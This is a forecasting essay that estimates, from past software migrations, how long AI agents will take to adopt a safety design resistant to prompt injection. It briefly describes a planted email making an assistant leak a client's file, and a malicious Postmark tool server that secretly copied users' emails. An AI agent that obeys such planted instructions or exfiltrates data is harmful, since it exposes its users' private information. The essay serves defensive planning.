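Reference-class forecasting uses the results of similar past projects to predict how a new one will go. Someone using it to plan a new kitchen would ask how long the neighbours' kitchens took, instead of adding up the builder's estimates for each step. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the approach in the 1970s because people who plan step by step tend to overlook delays.

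The method works best with many similar cases, chosen before anyone looks at the results. The past migrations of shared software don't offer that. Among the four internet upgrades without a common deadline, RPKI took about 12 years to reach half, HTTPS about 16 and IPv6 28, while DNSSEC has not got there after 21. Suppose these four were a random sample of one kind of migration. A fifth would then be equally likely to take any place in the order from shortest to longest, so with *n* past cases its chance of falling between the shortest and the longest is

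(*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1).

With four cases, that is only 60 percent. Even this is too high, because DNSSEC is still unfinished and may end up the longest of the four.

The four cases are not a random sample either. Researchers study famous migrations, and failed ones, such as the attempt to replace TCP/IP with OSI, are left out because they have no completion time. Leaving them out makes migrations look too fast. But few people write about upgrades that a provider finished overnight, so many quick migrations are missing too.

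The choice of cases can determine the estimate in advance. The internet upgrades suggest decades, the ARPANET suggests two years, and the forced WordPress update suggests weeks. Comparing every case on the same features makes it harder to pick only those that support a preferred estimate.

### How well each case fits

The last four rows describe AI agents as they are now.

| Case | Can one party change or refuse old systems? | Do old and new work together? | Full fix ready at the start? | Who bears the harm of waiting? | New hardware? | Enforcement |
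|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Partly (browser makers) | Yes | Yes | Mostly visitors | No | Warnings |
| IPv6 | No | No | Yes | Mostly new networks | Some | None |
| DNSSEC | No | Yes | Yes | Users | No | None |
| RPKI | Partly (large networks) | Yes | Partly | Owners and other networks | No | Large networks reject bad routes |
| ARPANET | Yes | Through relays | Yes | The whole network | No | Yes |
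| Train control | Yes | Yes | No | Passengers and crews | Yes | Yes, after extensions |
| Chip cards | Partly (card networks) | Yes | Yes, for counterfeits | Banks, then shops | Yes | Liability |
| Post-quantum encryption | Partly (large providers) | Yes | Partly | Users | Little | Mostly none yet |
| Chrome extensions | Yes | Yes | Partly | Users | No | Yes |
| Android permissions | Yes | Yes | Partly | Users | No | On updated apps |
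| Amazon metadata service | Yes, but unused | Yes | Nearly | Customers and their users | No | None |
| Memory-safe languages | No | Yes | Yes | Users | No | None |
| Spectre | Partly (chip makers) | Yes | No | Owners and users | Yes | None |
| SQL injection | No | Yes | Yes | Users | No | None |
| MCP's stateless revision | No | Mostly | Yes | Owners of busy servers | No | None |
| Retired AI models | Yes | No | Yes | The application's owner | No | Yes |
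| GitHub's Copilot rebuild | Yes | Yes | Yes | GitHub | No | By GitHub |
| **Hosted products** | Yes | Mostly | For some tasks | Customers and outsiders | No | The provider could |
| **Business agents** | Partly | Mostly | For some tasks | Owners and outsiders | No | The provider could, in part |
| **Tool servers** | No | Depends on the design | For some tasks | Mostly other people | No | The main agents could |
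| **Self-hosted agents** | No | Depends on the design | For some tasks | Owners and outsiders | No | Almost nobody could |

For hosted products, the cases that deserve the most weight are GitHub's rebuild, Chrome's extensions, and the websites whose large providers turned on post-quantum encryption for them, because in each case one company could change many users' systems itself. OpenAI's 11-day pause to rebuild its training controls is a weaker guide, since a company selling an email assistant can't switch it off for that long.

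For business agents, the closest matches are HTTPS after 2015 and Amazon's metadata service. In both cases, suppliers had the new software ready, but each customer's settings or hosting plan determined whether it took effect. HTTPS shows how quickly customers switch when the supplier makes the change free and automatic, and Amazon's service shows the slower pace when the supplier mostly leaves the choice to them. Research on older software supports the slower pace. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that most programs using popular Java libraries stay on the version they started with.

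The closest precedents for tool servers are the networks that adopted RPKI and the tool servers that have been moving to MCP's stateless revision. IPv6 and DNSSEC are relevant only if the new standard breaks compatibility or requires both sides to adopt it.

WordPress and the owner-run websites in the post-quantum scans are the two extremes for self-hosted agents. WordPress could push an update to other people's machines, whereas the website owners had to act themselves. Wang and colleagues also point to research on QUIC, a newer way of carrying web traffic, which found that large operators switched almost all their systems at once, while owners who managed their own took years. An average across both groups would have been misleading about each.

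Train control and Spectre count for little in this estimate because much of their delay came from physical equipment. Android's move to memory-safe languages also counts for little because old code, unlike old agents, becomes safer as developers find its bugs.

### Ranges for the four groups

Each estimate starts from the date when owners in the group can get a replacement that does nearly all of the old work and supports any standard they need to connect with others. Shares are of all the systems running in the group at the time, except that hosted products are counted by usage. The baseline assumes that each group stays about the same size, that new systems use the new design, and that no law or incident speeds up replacement. Each range has roughly a two-in-three chance of containing the outcome, which is also a judgement.

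Several anchors require a conversion at a constant rate. For example, more than 75 percent of provider-run websites used post-quantum encryption 19 months after NIST finished the first methods. If 25 percent remained at that point, half had moved after

19 × ln(2)/ln(4) = 9.5 months,

and 90 percent would have moved after 19 × ln(10)/ln(4), or about 32 months. Only about 9 percent of owner-run websites had switched in the same 19 months. At that pace, half would take 11.6 years and 90 percent almost 39.

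The other conversions work the same way. After 2015, the unencrypted share of web traffic shrank by 38 percent a year at its slowest. At that rate, it would halve in 1.5 years and fall by 90 percent in 4.8 years. Amazon's customers took six years from the release to convert or replace half of their servers. If they keep converting or replacing about a quarter of the remaining servers each year, they will reach 90 percent about 11 years after the release. RPKI, growing by six percentage points a year, would reach 90 percent about 19 years after its design.

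| Group and milestone | Anchors (fast and slow) | Adjustments | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted products, majority | GitHub's rebuild, 3.3 months; provider-run post-quantum encryption, 9.5 months | Add about two months to the slow end for decisions on permissions | 3–12 months |
| Hosted products, 90% | GitHub's 3.3 months plus Chrome's 9-month switch-off; post-quantum encryption, 32 months | Round up the slow end because safer agents do less | 1–3 years |
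| Hosted products, switch-off | Chrome, 42 months from closing its store to new old-style extensions | Subtract the 16-month postponement for the fast end; add 6 months for exemptions at the slow end | 2–4 years |
| Business agents, majority | HTTPS after 2015, 1.5 years; Amazon metadata service, 6 years | Add half a year for decisions on permissions; subtract a year because companies rework agents often | 2–5 years |
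| Business agents, 90% | The same two cases, 4.8 and 11 years | The same | 5–10 years |
| Business agents, switch-off | 90% use, then a year's notice, as OpenAI gave for its Assistants API | None | 6–11 years, if providers close the old interface |
| Tool servers, majority | MCP upgrades and closures together, 11 months; RPKI, 12 years | Halve the monthly MCP rate because a safety retrofit asks more of owners; subtract 2 years from RPKI because shared libraries can supply much of the code | 2–10 years |
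| Tool servers, 90% | The same two cases, 37 months and 19 years | The same | 6–17 years |
| Tool servers, switch-off | 90% use, then the 12 months' notice in MCP's policy | None | 7–18 years, if the main agents refuse old servers |
| Self-hosted agents, majority | WordPress, 5 weeks; owner-run post-quantum encryption, 11.6 years | Lengthen to a year because owners must accept new limits; shorten by a third because people probably replace agents more often than websites | 1–8 years |
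| Self-hosted agents, 90% | WordPress's unrepaired fifth, halved in 20 months; post-quantum encryption, 39 years | Add the first year; shorten by a third | 3 to more than 20 years |
| Self-hosted agents, switch-off | Copies that no developer can recall | None | No date for the whole group |

The adjustments are the weakest part of this estimate. Nobody has measured how much longer owners take when a retrofit also requires them to decide who may read which mailbox. Halving MCP's monthly rate from 6 to 3 percent to account for this is a guess, and cutting it to 1.5 percent would be just as defensible. At 1.5 percent, the fast end of the estimate for majority use would be nearly four years instead of about two.

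Self-hosted agents could get a new safety architecture sooner than business agents. A popular open-source agent with automatic updates can replace its harness on most machines quickly, while only the company that wrote a business agent's harness can update it. But abandoned copies of the open-source agent would keep running the old harness for much longer.

Switch-off dates are the least certain. If model providers wait as long as Amazon has with its old metadata service, business agents will have no switch-off date. For self-hosted agents, the closest equivalent would be for the outside services they use to refuse them. This would follow the timetable for tool servers and would not affect agents that work only with local files.

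### The wait for a replacement, and calendar dates

For work that the user's request fully determines, a provider could turn one of the existing designs into a hosted product within a year. The makers of the software kits that business and self-hosted agents use might need six months to two years, because a kit has to suit many different agents.

Tool servers also need a standard for passing data separately from instructions, and that could take one to three years. A year looks possible because MCP's maintainers replaced their preferred method of registering software within eight months. NIST's missed dates are one reason to allow three. Bucknall and colleagues observe that free tools, warnings and mandates can speed up adoption only after the specification defines what owners should adopt.

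Adding these waits to the baseline and counting from December 2026 gives the following dates for majority use on tasks that existing designs can handle.

| Group | Wait | Time to majority use | Calendar range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted products | 0–1 year | 3–12 months | Early 2027 to late 2028 |
| Business agents | 0.5–2 years | 2–5 years | Mid-2029 to late 2033 |
| Tool servers | 1–3 years | 2–10 years | Late 2029 to late 2039 |
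| Self-hosted agents | 0.5–2 years | 1–8 years | Mid-2028 to late 2036 |

There is no usable replacement yet for the safety architecture of an email assistant that has to act on strangers' messages without asking anybody, so the replacement period has not begun. The wait could last as long as the search for a full fix to Spectre, which has already taken more than eight years, or be much shorter. Bucknall and colleagues compare prompt injection with phishing, which exploits human weaknesses that hardly change. An agent's weaknesses and defences both change with each new model, so past rates of progress are a weaker guide to the future for agents than for phishing.

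### Four scenarios

The baseline leaves out four developments that could change the pace. The table shows the time to 90 percent use, which is more sensitive to holdouts than the time to majority use is.

| Scenario | Hosted products | Business agents | Tool servers | Self-hosted agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1–3 years | 5–10 years | 6–17 years | 3 to more than 20 years |
| Hard deadline after 3 years | 1–3 years | 3–5 years | 3–5 years | Little change |
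| Severe incident | 8 months–2 years | 3–7 years | 4–11 years | 2 to more than 20 years |
| Coding ten times faster | 1–1.5 years | 4–7 years | 5–15 years | 3 to more than 20 years |
| Yearly doubling, all new systems safe | 1–3 years | 2–3 years | 2–3 years | 2–3 years |
| Yearly doubling, half of new systems on the old design | 1–3 years | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

In the hard-deadline scenario, model providers and the main makers of agent software refuse anything built on the old design starting three years after a replacement is ready. The ARPANET roughly kept to its date, while train control took 12.2 years instead of the planned 7.2, or 1.7 times as long. Multiplying three years by 1 and by 1.7 gives a range of about three to five years for business agents and tool servers, both for the replacement to reach 90 percent use and for the old design to be switched off. This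 estimate assumes that the technology already works when the deadline is set. If it doesn't, a delay like the railroads' is the more likely outcome. The deadline would not affect self-hosted agents that use no outside service.

A severe incident is more likely to start a migration than to finish it. In November 1988 a self-copying program, the Morris worm, disabled more than 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet. Bucknall and colleagues recount that later worms cost billions of dollars to fight, yet secure protocols still spread slowly. They also describe a minor incident with AI agents, in which an unofficial tool server for the email service Postmark gained trust over 15 versions before a new version secretly sent copies of users' emails to an outside server.

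An incident has more effect when a replacement is ready and the owners can see that they are exposed. HTTPS grew fastest in the years after the 2013 disclosures of mass surveillance, when free certificates also arrived. At its fastest pace, 90 percent of the remaining unencrypted traffic would have disappeared in 2.7 years instead of 4.8, a reduction of 44 percent. The disclosures were only one cause, so the scenario reduces each range by a third. The slow end for self-hosted agents stays the same, because owners who have forgotten about an agent won't react to news about it.

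The authorities might also learn less from an incident than they need to. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, including ways to shut down unwanted activity, notify the government and inform the public. It defines a "control incident" as one in which neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to act. An assistant that leaked a client's file because an attacker's planted email told it to would not meet this definition, although the leak would still be an ordinary security breach.

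**AI-assisted migration.** This scenario assumes that coding takes 60 percent of the migration time for hosted products, 30 percent for business agents and 10 percent for the other two groups. If AI makes coding ten times faster, migration takes 46, 73 and 91 percent of the baseline time, respectively. For hosted products, the saving applies only to the slow end of the range, because the fast end comes from GitHub's rebuild, which already used AI.

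**Continued growth.** More systems can make the migration look either better or worse. Let *g* be the yearly growth rate of a group, *h* the rate at which old systems leave the old design, and *u* the share of new systems that still use it. The old design's share then settles at

*u* · *g*/(*g* + *h*).

A group that doubles every year has *g* = ln(2), or about 0.69. At the fast end for tool servers, 3 percent of old servers leave each month, so *h* is about 0.37. If half of the new servers use the old design, the old design's share levels off at 0.5 × 0.69/(0.69 + 0.37), or about 33 percent. The group never reaches 90 percent on the new design while this growth continues. At the slow end, the old design's share levels off at about 42 percent.

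If every new server is safe, *u* is zero and the share of servers on the old design falls to 10 percent in ln(10)/(*g* + *h*) years, which is 2.2 years at the fast end and 2.8 at the slow end. But in the slow case, 69 percent of the original old servers would still be using it then, so a low share would not mean that the retrofit was nearly done. The past cases also include some growth, so this scenario counts some of it twice.

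The default for new tool servers could therefore matter more than anything done to existing ones in the next few years. More than half of the servers in the October survey had joined MCP's registry within about two months. Growth that fast can't last for years, but a single year of it with an unsafe default would leave far more systems to convert.

### Whether organisations or AI will set the pace

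Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that human and organisational change will limit the pace of social transformation more than AI's abilities will. Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They do not regard such bottlenecks as permanent, and ask how drug testing could become faster. Their essay announces a new research organisation and sets out its worldview, so it is an argument to test against the cases, not separate evidence about them.

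*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. The public and superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts were closer but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and someone who allowed six to 18 months for whatever they promised in six would have predicted progress well.

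Both can be right, because Todd scored forecasts of what AI can do, while Kapoor and colleagues write about what people do with it. The migration record mostly supports Kapoor and colleagues. Many of Amazon's customers left the old metadata service on, and many developers replaced retired models late. Neither job usually took much coding, but both required someone to notice the problem and decide to act.

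Todd's result is a good reason to doubt that the steps outside coding will always be slow. If AI also halved the time organisations take for those steps, the estimates would fall by roughly half. Business agents would reach 90 percent use in about two to four years, instead of four to seven with faster coding alone, and tool servers would take three to eight years instead of five to 15.

To get the larger saving, companies would have to let AI find their old agents, propose permissions, test the result and follow up with suppliers, with a person approving the outcome. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks with a clear check and its results on open-ended tasks, and report that expert reviewers rejected research papers that AI agents had produced. Rewriting a harness has a clear check if the tests are good, but deciding whether the accounts department may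 keep its automatic forwarding is open-ended because the answer depends on what the company wants.

For now, the longer ranges therefore deserve more weight for business agents and tool servers, while hosted products are already close to the pace Todd's findings would suggest. Forecasters have a record of underestimating AI, which is a reason to revise the longer ranges quickly if companies start to delegate these decisions. Faster progress would also help attackers, who don't need approval to use a better model.
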